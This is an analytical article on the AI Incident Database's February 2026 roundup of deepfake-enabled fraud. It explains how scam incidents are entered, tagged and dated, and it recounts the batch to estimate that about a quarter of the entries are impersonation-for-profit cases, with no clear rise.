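# The AI Incident Database's February 2026 analysis of deepfake fraud

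## What did the AI Incident Database publish in February 2026?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a free public archive of cases in which an AI system has reportedly caused harm or come close to it. On 2 February 2026 its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, posted a review of the 108 entries added over the previous three months. The review covered AI harms of every kind, but it opened with fraud, under the heading "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI to show a person doing or saying something they did not. Four days later The Guardian reported the review as a study that had found such fraud on an "industrial scale", a phrase Atherton had not used, and other outlets followed. The review gives no total for deepfake fraud and does not measure its growth.

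### The database and its vocabulary

The machine-learning researcher Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database with sponsorship from the Partnership on AI, a cooperative of companies and non-profits. He modeled it on aviation, which keeps records of its failures to make flying safer. McGregor argued in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) that AI had no such collective memory, so companies kept making the same mistakes. Collecting began in 2018, according to the Digital Safety Research Institute's *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*. The database opened to the public in November 2020 with more than 1,000 documents. By January 2026 it held over 5,000, according to McGregor's *Funding the AIID* (2026). *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) lists it as one of two prominent archives of AI harms in active use.

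The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit on a tight budget, now runs the archive. The AI Incident Database's staff page lists McGregor as executive director and Atherton as lead editor. Atherton has a doctorate in English and teaches at Georgetown University. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), the review before February's, reflects that background by drawing openly on literary and cultural criticism to interpret the new entries. These posts are an editor's essays on a growing collection, not statistical papers.

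*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) briefly defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". A near harm is a case where something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a bank employee stepping in before the victim of a voice-cloning scam transfers the money. The definition includes "alleged" because editors collect what news articles, court filings and official notices contain without ruling on whether it is true. Nearly every title in the February list includes some form of "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly".

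A report is one such article or document. Editors attach each report to a numbered entry, and that number is the incident ID. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that one ID may hold many reports, since a second article or a later lawsuit about the same event does not start a new entry. Each ID adds one to the count of entries, regardless of how many people were affected or how much they lost. Incident 1256 covers 5,000 Swedish investors who reportedly lost 500 million kronor to deepfake advertisements, while Incident 1339 covers one playschool owner in Indore, India, who reportedly lost 97,500 rupees (about $1,080) to a cloned voice.

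Every entry also has an incident date, when the harm reportedly happened, and a date added, when editors created the entry. The two can be years apart. The entries that editors created between November 2025 and January 2026 include a political deepfake from the Delhi election of February 2020 and an Ottawa couple's loss of CA$177,023 to a fake Elon Musk investment scheme, with an incident date in October 2023.

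Deepfake fraud differs from the examples the AIID uses to introduce itself, which are an autonomous car that kills a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that sets off a market crash and a facial recognition system that gets an innocent person arrested. In those examples the system does something its operators do not want, whereas in a deepfake scam the software may work perfectly and its user intends the harm. The AIID accepts both kinds of case, and Atherton and McGregor class the scams as misuse.

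On 2 February 2026 the AIID published a roundup, a blog post that reviews the batch of IDs editors have added since the last roundup. The AIID has published roundups regularly since 2022, monthly at first and now every three months.

### The argument about fraud

The February post, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), covers Incidents 1254 to 1361. Fraud comes first and takes up three paragraphs. Atherton calls it "impersonation-for-profit," which means posing as a trusted person or institution to obtain money. The other themes are sexual deepfakes, many of them of schoolchildren; errors and manipulated images that carried the authority of courts and government agencies; chatbots that gave dangerous or false answers; and failures of self-driving cars and automated alert systems.

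The scams follow what Atherton calls a playbook, which starts with a face the target already knows. A politician, broadcaster, celebrity or business leader appears to endorse a product or an investment platform. The batch includes fake endorsements by Thai news presenters, Greece's finance minister, the premier of Western Australia, the prime minister of Malta and the president of Cyprus. Elon Musk's likeness appears in five of the entries that Atherton cites. The setting can matter as much as the face. One of the Musk videos imitated the television investment show *Dragons' Den*, and other fraudsters built fake news articles around their clips.

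Atherton (2026), in the *AI Incident Roundup* of 5 May, suggested that scams use local figures, even though Musk is famous everywhere, because a scam template usually needs someone or something familiar in the local context to work. The template itself can cross borders unchanged. On that account, scammers can swap the Maltese prime minister for the Greek finance minister and keep the rest of the scheme the same.

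The clip then reaches its audience through large social networks. The entries mention Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. A viewer who responds enters a "funnel", the marketing term for the steps that lead from an advertisement to a purchase. Here the last step is a transfer of money. A Florida couple reportedly lost $45,000 this way. An elderly American woman reportedly lost $50,000, which the fraudsters had her send through gift cards and cryptocurrency.

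Fraudsters use the same sequence to sell medical treatments. They have faked doctors' endorsements to sell a cream for lipedema, a disorder of the fatty tissue, and used Musk's likeness to advertise a "17-hour" diabetes treatment. Medical and investment fraud sometimes overlap. In Incident 1314, a deepfake doctor reportedly helped draw a Florida grandmother into a $200,000 investment scam.

Atherton concludes from these cases that a deepfake only has to be plausible enough, for long enough, to get someone who notices the clip to act on it, even if it would not survive close inspection. If that is right, better-looking deepfakes are only part of the problem, and perhaps a small part, because a mediocre one is enough if it reaches enough people who are not looking closely.

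The phrase "industrial fraud stack" borrows from software, where a stack is a set of layers that work together to deliver a service, and the front end is the layer that the user sees. Atherton claims that the deepfake is only the front end, and that the layers behind it are the advertising systems that find an audience and the arrangements for collecting the money. The fraud is repeatable because the clips cost little to produce, fraudsters can adjust them according to what draws clicks and messages, and the platforms' targeting systems show fraudulent advertisements to the people most likely to respond, just as they do ordinary ones.

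The evidence for these layers is uneven. Atherton cites only one entry for the advertising systems, Incident 1268, which concerns reports that Meta's automated advertising and targeting systems enabled large-scale fraud revenue. He cites none for the low cost or the constant adjustment, although both are plausible given how cheap the tools have become. The recurrence of one script is much better supported, since readers can see it in the entries. But five similar Musk scams may come from one organisation or from five groups that copied one another, and Atherton does not try to determine which.

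The argument was not new. In a post three months earlier, Atherton had already remarked on how "ordinary" deepfake-enabled fraud had become and compared the deception to "a kind of parallel infrastructure". (Atherton updated that post in March 2026, so some of its wording may be newer than the February post's.) The earlier post gave special attention to "Quantum AI", an investment fraud that reportedly began around 2020 and has since spread across many countries. The February batch includes another part of that fraud, a fake endorsement by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest. The February post describes the fraud theme as "in keeping with previous roundups", so the "now" in its heading does not refer to an observed change from one batch to the next.

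### The exact wording, and two meanings of "industrial"

The press coverage focused on a few phrases. In the post, "default business model" appears in the heading of the fraud section and "industrial fraud stack" in its last paragraph. "Industrial scale" does not appear anywhere. At the end of the post, Atherton proposes "industrialized plausibility" as a better name than "superintelligence" for the dominant threat in the batch as a whole, and expresses it as the sum "cheap realism + distribution + weak verification = industrialized credibility capture".

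The post calls impersonation for profit "the largest, most repetitive thread" in the batch and cites numbered entries as examples, but it gives no total. Counting the citations would not give one either, because the list at the end of the post includes scams that the fraud section omits, such as a romance fraud in which a British widow reportedly lost $600,000 to a fake Jason Momoa. The next roundup, in May, gave a count for each theme. In the following *AI Incident Roundup*, of 11 August, Atherton (2026) warned readers to treat the themes as editorial groupings, not as measures of how often a harm occurred.

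The fraud section contains no claims about growth. One heading in the post includes the phrase "expanding in both scale and operationalization", but it belongs to the section on sexual deepfakes.

"Default" is the strongest of these words. Taken literally, it means that fraudsters now routinely use deepfakes, which is a claim about fraud in general. The AIID cannot test that claim because it only includes incidents in which an AI system played a part, so it has no record of scams run without AI to compare with the deepfakes. A looser reading, that the deepfake endorsement has become a standard product with a settled script, fits the entries well and is probably what Atherton meant.

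"Industrial" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that people organise a fraud by dividing the labour, reusing templates and continually testing what works, or it can mean that there is a lot of fraud. The two often go together, but they don't have to. Three people with a good template and an advertising account could work in this organised way and still have only a few dozen victims, while thousands of unconnected amateurs with voice-cloning apps could cause huge losses.

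The two meanings also call for different evidence. A handful of well-documented cases can show that organised deepfake fraud exists. Showing that it is widespread requires a count of victims or losses, and some idea of what share of real cases that count includes. Atherton's phrases all belong to the first meaning. A stack is a way of arranging work, and "industrialized plausibility" is about how cheaply and repeatably fraudsters can convince people. "Industrial scale" belongs to the second meaning. It is easy to slip from the first to the second, especially when the same post uses words like "default" and "largest". Atherton does not seem to have minded the shift. In the May roundup, he mentioned that Aisha Down's Guardian article had taken up his analysis, and he did not correct it.

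A case that the AI Incident Database added later in 2026 shows both meanings. In September prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly used voice-cloning technology. The group was organised industrially, with separate teams for "lead generation", "new customers", "public relations" and "returning customers". Prosecutors put the number of victims at more than 20,000 since 2022 and the losses at at least NT$900 million, or about US$28 million. The AIID records the whole case as a single entry, Incident 1824, as it does the case of the playschool owner in Indore.

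## How does a scam become an entry in the database?

The AIID does no reporting of its own, so a scam can only become an entry if a newspaper, a court, a regulator or somebody on social media has described it in public. Incident 1261, about the premier of Western Australia, is a fairly ordinary fraud entry from the February batch, and its history shows most of the steps.

On a Friday in November 2025, a member of the public told Western Australia's consumer protection agency about a pop-up advertisement on YouTube. According to the Australian broadcaster ABC's *Deepfake AI ad featuring WA Premier Roger Cook prompts latest scam warning* (2025), the advertisement showed a deepfake of Cook claiming that people who put in $400 were making about $19,200 on average in their first month. Officials identified the web domain's holder and asked for the advertisement's removal. Cook disowned the video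 on Saturday afternoon.

### Submitting a report

Anyone can submit an article about a scam to the AI Incident Database, which credits contributors on a public leaderboard. The submitter enters the article's address, title, author, publication date and full text into a form, and can propose a date for the incident. Submitters who recognise the incident as one already in the database can enter its ID. Otherwise, they leave that field blank so that an editor can create a new ID.

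These details come from Atherton and McGregor's current guide, dated October 2026, eight months after the February roundup. The guide partly records practices that editors already followed, but some of its rules may be newer than the February entries.

The time between publication and entry varies a lot. Taiwan's Central News Agency reported the Taipei voice-cloning indictments on 2 September 2026, and the story entered the archive in mid-November. The Cook case probably took only days, since an editor assigned the preceding ID on 8 November, the day Cook responded.

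ABC's story is the only report attached to Incident 1261, although other newsrooms covered the scam. The West Australian ran its own article, Runciman's *WA Premier Roger Cook features in investment scam on YouTube*, behind a paywall. Atherton and McGregor prefer a free source when two are equally good, and they discourage rewrites that add no new facts. The number of reports on an entry is therefore a poor guide to how much press a scam received, let alone how much harm it did.

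### Testing it against the definition

An editor then asks whether the source describes an incident. Atherton and McGregor break the definition into five questions. Is there a specific event? Can the editor identify an AI system, even if nobody knows the exact model? Did that system help cause the harm? Is there real harm, or a credible near miss? And does at least one source support the essentials?

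The question about cause is the difficult one for fraud. Editors must ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The answer is easy for the Cook advertisement, because the fake endorsement is the whole pitch. It is harder for a romance scam that runs for months on text messages and uses a cloned voice in two phone calls, because a patient fraudster might have succeeded without the calls. Editors have to guess, usually from a short news story.

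Under the guide, a scam can count as an incident once fraudsters use the deceptive material against a target, whether or not anyone pays. ABC, for example, did not report that anyone had lost money to the fake Cook. The fraud entries in the February batch are therefore a mix of completed thefts and advertisements with no known victim, and each adds one to the count.

A source that fails the test may still enter the archive as an "issue", the AIID's term for a hazard that has not yet led to a known event. Editors normally file studies that report a pattern without identifying particular cases as issues too. A regulator's estimate of a country's total losses to deepfake scams would therefore not ordinarily become an incident, even though it would be far better evidence of how common the scams are than any single case. The Swedish total of 500 million kronor did become an incident because editors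 could treat it as one bounded episode.

The criteria for inclusion have also changed over time. The AI Incident Database describes them as "adaptive" and adds rules as new kinds of cases arise, so two similar scams from different years may have been judged under different rules.

### Writing the title and description

If the event is new, an editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters. *Incident 1261*, for example, describes the Cook video in its title as an "Alleged AI-Generated Deepfake" used in an investment scam on YouTube. The editor states the scam as fact and applies "alleged" only to the use of AI.

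Readers can tell which claims are in doubt by where editors put qualifiers such as "purportedly" and "allegedly." In the title about the Indore playschool owner, a "purportedly" AI-cloned voice was "allegedly" used to defraud the owner, so both how the voice was made and what it was used for are in doubt. The Swedish title has "purportedly" before "AI-Generated" but no qualifier on the claim that the advertisements defrauded 5,000 investors. Atherton and McGregor ask for qualifiers when a claim rests on a source's allegation or a pending lawsuit. Editors may drop them once a court or regulator has formally found a violation.

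Editors check the sources rather than the clips themselves, and must confirm that an article states that the material was AI-generated, not just that someone suspected it or that the footage had been altered in some way. According to the guide, a detection tool's output may not be enough to state AI generation as fact. If later reporting undermines the claim, editors are supposed to revise, reclassify or remove the entry.

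The published evidence that the Cook video used AI came from Trish Blake, the state's consumer protection commissioner. Blake told ABC that, when the video was viewed slowly, the lips did not move in time with the words and the hands looked a bit unusual. That is reasonable evidence, and a fake video endorsement by a serving premier is unlikely to be anything else. But it is an official's observation rather than a forensic test, and nobody has publicly identified the software. Blake also thought the best deepfakes were already impossible to spot by eye. If so, people can miss a deepfake, but they can also mistake a good human mimic for AI, particularly after a phone call that nobody recorded. The use of AI is probably least certain in the voice-cloning entries.

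Summarising also introduces errors. Blake said that scammers in general "need no more than 10 seconds" of someone's video and voice to make a deepfake. In the AIID's description, this became a claim that the Cook advertisement "reportedly uses less than 10 seconds of real footage and voice", which ABC did not report. The error doesn't affect any count, but it is a good reason to read the attached article before relying on a description.

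### Choosing a date

The editor also has to give the incident a single date. Under the guide, this is the day the harmful event happened, if known. Otherwise, editors work down a list of substitutes that ends with the main source's publication date. Incident 1261 is dated 8 November 2025, the Saturday Cook responded, although the agency had heard about the advertisement the day before and it may have been running for longer.

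The Swedish case is more troublesome than a difference of one day. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1256* is dated 24 October 2025, which an editor's note explains is the date of the earliest Swedish-language report, by the broadcaster TV4. The fraud reportedly went on throughout 2025, and nobody knows when it started. Anyone who sorts the entries by month will therefore find the whole fraud, with its thousands of victims, under October.

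### Tags for the people and systems involved

Editors then record who allegedly developed the AI system, who deployed it and who was harmed, along with the systems implicated. In a deepfake scam, the developer is usually unknown, the deployer is the fraudster, and the harmed parties include both the people targeted and the person impersonated. Incident 1261 originally listed "Unknown scammers" as deployers and YouTube among the implicated systems. Its harmed parties included Cook, Australian investors, "Truth" and "Epistemic integrity", meaning people's ability to find out what is true.

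Editors have since changed these tags. The Japanese version of the page, the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1261*, no longer includes the "Unknown" labels or "Truth". This follows the current guide's instruction to use an informative role such as "Scammers" instead of "Unknown".

Each tag has a page listing the entries that use it, but these pages do not work well for counting deepfake fraud. The AI Incident Database applies the tag closest to the February roundup's theme, "Victims of deepfake-enabled fraud", to some large investment scams but not to the Swedish, Forrest and Cook entries, which Atherton cites as examples of impersonation for profit. All three have the tag "Scammers", but that tag also fits frauds in which nobody impersonates anyone.

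Editors have also used some tags inconsistently. The guide classifies technologies as implicated systems, and companies or people as developers. But several entries on the AI Incident Database's page for the *Deepfake technology* tag list the technology itself as a developer. The Andrew Forrest entry has the reverse mistake, listing audio-technology developers as systems. One entry on fake kidnapping calls lists "Epistemic integrity" as an implicated AI system. Atherton and McGregor caution that tag totals can change when editors merge or clean up labels, even if nothing new has happened.

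### The taxonomies, and a missing category

After publication, trained people classify entries more formally, using fixed sets of categories called taxonomies. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the two most prominent.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, designed one of the two classification systems to classify harm. It separates tangible harms from intangible ones, and harm that has happened from harm that might. Financial loss is one of its categories, so a successful deepfake scam would clearly fit. The other system, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers causes. Its users record what a system was for, what techniques it used and what technical fault probably led to the harm, and they mark how confident they are in each judgement. It doesn't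 suit scams well, because the software may have no fault.

Neither set of classifications covers much of the archive. In September 2024, when the AIID had more than 750 incidents, 214 (under 30%) had CSET classifications and 188 (about 25%) had Goals, Methods, and Failures classifications. Paeth and colleagues say the CSET work was meant to show what annotation could do, not to label every incident. Incident IDs have since passed 1,800. The Swedish and Forrest entries have neither classification, only one that a language model assigned for a separate project at MIT.

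"Impersonation for profit" is Atherton's name for a theme in one blog post, not an official category. It isn't one of the guide's preferred terms, and the guide's advice on recurring cases puts "Synthetic Media, Deepfakes, and Impersonation" and "Scams, Fraud, and Coercion" under separate headings. In the May 2026 roundup, Atherton called the nearest theme "Synthetic-media scams and consumer fraud", and by August had changed it to "AI-enabled scams, impersonation, and fraud infrastructure". The August wording includes the software and websites behind a scam, which need not impersonate anyone. Readers therefore can't look up a label to find how many of the 108 entries belong to the February theme.

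### One entry or many?

Even with a perfect label, it would be unclear what the total measured. The reported Swedish losses, about $52.5 million, are roughly 49,000 times the loss of the playschool owner in Indore, yet each case is one entry. This is sensible for an archive meant to help people find and learn from events. It is a problem only if somebody uses the number of entries to measure the amount of fraud.

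Paeth and colleagues recognised the difficulty in an earlier scandal, in which an algorithm helped Dutch officials wrongly accuse families of benefit fraud. Editors could record the whole scandal as one incident or the harm to each family as a separate one. Paeth and colleagues saw a similar choice in long disinformation campaigns, where some individual fakes receive enough coverage to justify an entry while the rest are known only as part of the campaign. Editors' decisions often depend on whether journalists report the events together or separately.

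Deepfake investment fraud has the same structure, and "Quantum AI" is the clearest example. Its central entry, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1236*, has 28 reports. In a note on an earlier version of the page, an editor described it as an ongoing cluster of related events. The earlier title referred only to the "Quantum AI Scam", but editors later widened the entry's scope and renamed it "Quantum AI and Related AI-Themed Investment Scams".

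Several parts of the scheme also have their own IDs. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1260* is about a single Facebook clip of Andrew Forrest from January 2024. According to a note in the entry, editors first added the case on 30 October 2025 as part of the Quantum AI cluster, then gave it its own ID on 8 November. CryptoPotato's *Deepfake Alert* (2024), a cryptocurrency news article about the clip, is also attached to the central entry.

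That change put the Forrest case in the February batch, although nothing about the fraud had changed since January 2024. Incident 1236 is in the previous batch, so February would have had one fewer fraud entry if the editor had left the clip in the cluster.

Other entries about Quantum AI vary widely in how much they cover. Incident 1411 is about a fake video of the British presenter Lara Lewington, and Incident 1549 is about one of Micheál Martin, the Irish head of government. Another entry covers 143 advertisements, which together count as one incident, just as the Forrest clip does. More than 100 of the advertisements reportedly impersonated Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, and according to the AI Incident Database, up to 462,000 people may have seen them.

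The current guide allows this overlap on purpose. Editors may keep both a campaign and one of its parts when the part has a date, victim, place or consequence that people would find useful to look up separately. They are not supposed to create an entry for every post or transaction. Within those limits, editors have a lot of discretion. One February entry, Incident 1338, combines fake endorsements for health and investment products in both Montenegro and Bosnia and Herzegovina. A few months later, four Croatian scams got separate entries, each built around a different public figure.

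When the same AI system causes a similar harm in a similar way, AIID editors can group the new case under the original incident as a "variant" instead of giving it its own number. But Atherton and McGregor advise against this if the system is unknown in either case, and in deepfake scams it nearly always is. The rules therefore make it hard to group scams that follow the same script, unless editors declare them a single campaign.

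### Where editors look

Besides deciding what to do with reports that arrive, editors search for others, and these searches may affect a batch more than any rule about boundaries.

Between February and April 2026, Atherton ran "concentrated searches" of news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and southeastern Europe for cases the archive had missed. The resulting batch had 109 entries. Atherton placed 22 of them under scams, the largest theme. At least nine of the 22 came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and seven of those nine dated from 2023 or 2024.

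Without the nine, the scam theme would have had 13 entries and fallen behind political misinformation, which had 16. The comparison is rough because the searches also turned up some political cases. The scams were real, even if they were old or local, and leaving them out would have made the record worse. But they entered the database in spring 2026 because of what Atherton was reading then, not because of what fraudsters were doing.

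By contrast, a search of Kosovo's media a few months later found mostly political incidents. Reports of AI-generated videos around an election had led Atherton to look closely at the local press and then work backwards in time. At least 15 of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. Only one is a scam, a fake advertisement for a joint remedy. The other 14 are political and make up more than half of that roundup's 25 entries on political influence, though Kosovo has fewer than two million people. Atherton warned readers not to take the cluster as a sign of how often such harms occur there.

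The two searches made different themes prominent because they began from different interests and found different material. The February post does not mention a comparable search, so there is no particular reason to think that one produced its fraud theme. Still, the two searches show that a collection depends on what editors pay attention to as well as what happens in the world. "Largest thread" describes what editors had collected by the end of January, and what can be inferred from that about the frequency of fraud is a separate problem.

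### Who does the work

Much of that attention seems to come from one person, Atherton. He is the only editor named on the Swedish, Forrest and Cook entries, he describes both regional searches in the first person, and he writes the roundups. One reader who has handled hundreds of cases will notice a recurring script that a rotating staff might miss. But the same person can also decide what enters the archive, where one incident ends and another begins, and which pattern to put at the top of the review.

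In his January 2026 post *Funding the AIID*, McGregor describes the work as detailed and says people annotate every report by hand, though he does not give the number of staff. The collection keeps growing, and had reached 6,173 reports by May, according to McGregor's *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026).

Money was tight largely because of traffic to the site, which had more than 400,000 active users in 2025 and outgrew the free capacity of its servers that December. In November alone, people and perhaps AI agents downloaded the equivalent of nearly 80,000 copies of the whole database. Donations have to cover hosting as well as entering and labelling new incidents.

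McGregor doubted that philanthropic grants suited routine maintenance and looked instead to companies that help others manage AI risk and comply with rules. The AIID began a one-year trial with a small group of these companies as sponsors, led by the firm Trustible. Sponsors get early access to the data and "direct input into the development of the database". McGregor does not say that they can choose or veto entries, but their services are easier to sell when AI incidents are numerous and well known.

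## How many of the 108 entries were impersonation for profit, and was that a rise?

In the February post, Atherton discusses impersonation for profit as a theme and gives examples but no total. Of the 108 titles listed at the end, about 25 (23%) are clear cases, which supports his description of fraud as the largest theme. The same count gives 22 entries in the next batch and 21 in the one after that, so there is no clear rise.

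### The 18 cases that Atherton cites

The fraud section cites 19 incident IDs. Eighteen are impersonation cases, with 15 in the passage on investment scams and Elon Musk and three in the passage on health (1314, 1341 and 1359). The other is Incident 1268, which concerns fraud and Meta's advertising systems. The AI in that case helped determine who saw the advertisements, and nobody used it to pose as anyone.

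Eighteen entries would be 17% of the 108, which is too low because the fraud section omits some scams. The post cites only 50 of the 108 entries by number, and 18 of those 50 would be 36%, which is no more reliable. Both percentages depend on how many examples the post gives.

### A recount of the full list

This recount includes an entry if its title describes someone reportedly using AI to pose as an institution or a person, real or invented, to obtain money. The scam need not have succeeded, since the AIID also accepts attempts. The recount excludes impersonation for politics or harassment, and fraud in which the AI did something other than impersonate.

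| Type of case | Incident IDs | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Investment pitches and related scams | 1254, 1255, 1256, 1260, 1261, 1271, 1276, 1288, 1289, 1290, 1293, 1306, 1314, 1319, 1325, 1328, 1338 | 17 |
| Health and wellness products | 1317, 1341, 1359 | 3 |
| Romance scams | 1285, 1327 | 2 |
| Voice scams | 1280, 1339 | 2 |
| Appeals by fake pastors | 1355 | 1 |
| All clear cases | | 25 |
| Doubtful cases | 1275, 1287, 1291, 1304, 1321, 1331 | 6 |

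Seven of the 25 clear cases are missing from Atherton's examples. Two of them closely fit the playbook he describes: a deepfake investment video that reportedly cost a Turkish couple 1.5 million lira (about $35,000), and the fake endorsements in Montenegro and Bosnia and Herzegovina. He probably left them out because he already had plenty of examples.

Most of the other five scams do not depend on a famous face in an advertisement. In the fake Jason Momoa romance, the fraudster dealt with one person over time. Another romance scammer reportedly took one bitcoin from a recently divorced investor. The cloned voice in Indore was aimed at a single playschool owner, and the "Phantom Hacker" scheme reportedly used AI to manipulate voices and identities. Atherton's playbook therefore describes most, but not all, of the fraud in the batch.

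Somebody reportedly paid the scammers in 11 of the 25 titles, including the patient who bought the lipedema cream and the 5,000 Swedish investors. Most of the other 14 titles describe only the fake and what it promoted. Some full entries may record losses that their titles omit, but others have no known victim. In Incident 1288, for example, scammers allegedly used a deepfake of Guernsey's chief minister, Lindsay de Sausmarez, to promote a nonexistent investment scheme. The summary on the AI Incident Database's *Unknown generative AI tools* page mentions an official warning and police advice to ignore the posts, but nobody who lost money.

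### The doubtful cases

Six titles are harder to classify, and the largest case among them is a phishing campaign. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1275* says scammers sent more than 270,000 emails in 2025 that impersonated Services Australia and Centrelink, which handle Australian welfare payments. Analysts at the security company Mimecast reportedly said the attackers used AI tools. The scammers did pose as an institution, but the AI Incident Database's *Australian welfare recipients* page lists the harm as a risk of stolen login details and further exploitation, not a payment. There is also no sign of a fake face or voice. Counting the case would be reasonable under the rule, but it would extend the theme beyond deepfakes to ordinary phishing with better-written emails.

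In Incident 1291, a South Korean fraud ring allegedly used deepfake identities to traffic people into scam operations in Cambodia. The ring presumably wanted to make money, but it used the deepfakes to obtain workers. In Incident 1304, the appliance company Whirlpool reportedly used AI-altered footage of a North Carolina state senator in a Brazilian advertisement. That is commercial misuse of a likeness, which is very different from an anonymous scammer collecting deposits.

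Two more incidents could involve an attempt to get money, but their titles are not enough to tell. In a Mumbai High Court filing, Shilpa Shetty alleges AI-enabled impersonation and misuse of her likeness (Incident 1321). In Incident 1287, somebody reportedly used a deepfake impersonation on Facebook to target the daughter of a Scot in a coma.

The sixth case, Incident 1331, belongs with political misinformation. Its title mentions only that deepfake videos impersonated Yanis Varoufakis, the Greek economist and politician, on YouTube and social media. The summary on the AI Incident Database's *Yanis Varoufakis* page adds that the fake Varoufakis made invented political statements, and that some videos came back under new accounts after platforms removed them. It does not mention any attempt to take money from viewers. A popular fake channel might earn advertising revenue, but counting the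 case on that basis would also mean counting the deepfakes of the American columnist George Will commenting on Donald Trump (Incident 1346).

Adding the five unsettled cases to the 25 clear ones gives 30, or 28% of the batch. A stricter rule that counted only imitations of real people or institutions might exclude two of the clear cases, the bitcoin romance (1327) and the "deepfake influencers" who sold wellness products on TikTok (1359). Neither title identifies a real person, and the scammers may have invented the characters. Excluding both would leave 23 clear cases, or 21%.

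Impersonation for profit therefore made up between 20% and 30% of the 108 entries, with 23% as the best single estimate. That figure is based on titles, which editors sometimes revise, so a recount from the full entries might reclassify a few cases, but it is unlikely to raise the share from about a quarter to a half.

### Was fraud the largest theme?

The obvious category to compare with fraud is synthetic sexual imagery, which Atherton discusses next. Thirteen titles clearly describe it. Eight of these concern images of school pupils, including a case at a school in Zacatecas, Mexico, that reportedly involved at least 400 minors. The other five include Grok's sexualized images of adults and children on X, and sexual deepfakes used in a harassment campaign against Hong Kong exiles.

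Three further entries may not belong to this theme. In Incident 1284, an AI platform called Secret Desires reportedly exposed nearly two million sensitive images, so it is as much a data leak as a case of image-making. Incident 1349 concerns sexual abuse images of identified victims in a dataset for training nudity detectors, so the images were apparently real. In Incident 1345, somebody allegedly used a deepfake video to harass a Washington state trooper, but it is unclear from the title whether the video was sexual. With all three included, the theme has 16 entries.

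Political misinformation comes closer in number, although the February post has no separate section for it. Fifteen titles fit, including the fake broadcast announcing that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn from Ireland's presidential election and the false images of Nicolás Maduro's capture. A generous count would reach 19 by adding four entries about hoaxes, news events and public awards, such as the fake videos of the Louvre robbery.

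| Theme | Clear cases | With doubtful cases | Clear cases dated November 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation for profit | 25 | 30 | 15 |
| Political misinformation | 15 | 19 | 11 |
| Synthetic sexual imagery | 13 | 16 | 3 |

Atherton's claim that fraud was the largest thread holds on every version of the count. Even the strictest figure for fraud (23) exceeds the most generous figure for politics (19). He also called it the "most repetitive", which is harder to measure, but the 17 variations on an investment pitch fit that description.

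The last column shows how much older cases affect the counts. Only three of the 13 entries on sexual imagery have incident dates in the three months of the batch. Most of the school cases happened earlier, some in 2024. Fraud still has the most entries among recent incidents, but its lead over political misinformation falls from ten entries to four.

The ranking depends on how finely one divides the entries. A single category for every harmful fake of a real person would include most of the fraud, most of the political entries and nearly all the sexual imagery. If fraud were split by method, investment pitches, at 17 entries, would be only slightly ahead of political misinformation.

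### When the scams happened

Fifteen of the 25 clear fraud cases have incident dates between November 2025 and January 2026. The other ten are older.

| Incident date | Incident IDs | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1276, 1280 | 2 |
| 2024 | 1260 | 1 |
| January to October 2025 | 1254, 1255, 1256, 1288, 1289, 1290, 1359 | 7 |
| November 2025 | 1261, 1271, 1285 | 3 |
| December 2025 | 1293, 1306, 1314, 1317, 1319, 1325, 1327, 1338, 1341 | 9 |
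| January 2026 | 1328, 1339, 1355 | 3 |

Only 15 of the 25 deepfake scams in the batch are dated within the three months. The other ten are older scams that editors added late. The oldest is the Ottawa couple's loss to a fake Elon Musk, dated 1 October 2023, and the Phantom Hacker entry is dated less than three weeks later.

The nine fraud cases in December are weak evidence of a rise, because December was the busiest month for the whole batch, with 31 of the 108 entries, compared with 18 in November and 13 in January. Fraud made up 29% of the December entries and 23% of the January ones, a difference that two or three cases could produce. Of the 62 entries dated within the three months, 15 were fraud. That is 24%, almost exactly fraud's share of the full list, so the fraud cases were no more recent than the batch as a whole.

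Even these dates are approximate. The Australian phishing campaign, for example, is dated 17 November 2025, but according to an editor's note in the AI Incident Database, that is when The Sydney Morning Herald first reported it. The campaign had apparently been running since about July, at an average of 70,000 emails a month, and would have fallen outside the three months if editors had used its start date. The Swedish fraud has the same problem, and some of the December scams may have started well before anyone reported them.

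### What a count by tag would show

The AI Incident Database's tags are no substitute for reading the titles, even when a tag seems to fit the theme. In late November 2026, the *Impersonation scammers* page listed 14 incidents. Only one came from the February batch, the case of an elderly American woman who reportedly lost $50,000 to a fake Musk (incident 1328). By that page's count, impersonation for profit made up less than 1% of the batch.

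Counting entries by the tag would also show a misleading rise, as if impersonation scams had barely existed until the autumn of 2026. The tag appears on one entry from the February batch, none from the next batch and one, about a fake of the YouTube star MrBeast, from the batch after that. It then appears on ten entries with IDs above 1618. Editors created all ten after the batch that ended in July 2026.

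Some of those ten are serious cases. Scammers allegedly cloned a lawyer's voice to help persuade Fideuram, an Italian private bank, to transfer about €95 million. New York prosecutors accused another ring of using AI to mimic executives and defraud companies of about $129 million. But the jump in the tag almost certainly comes from editors using it more often. The batches from November 2025 to July 2026 contain many impersonation scams without the tag. The AI Incident Database also applies it to an entry about a fake of the actor Ioan Gruffudd that allegedly convinced a fan they were in a romantic relationship with him, and the entry's title does not mention money.

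### Comparing the February batch with its neighbors

The roundups do not show whether fraud was rising, because they do not give the same count for several batches of equal length. According to the AI Incident Database's blog index, the reviews covered a single month for much of 2024 and then usually two months until the summer of 2025. The June and July 2025 review covered a little over sixty new entries. Comparing its number of scams with February's would exaggerate any increase, because the February batch covers an extra month and has over 40 more entries.

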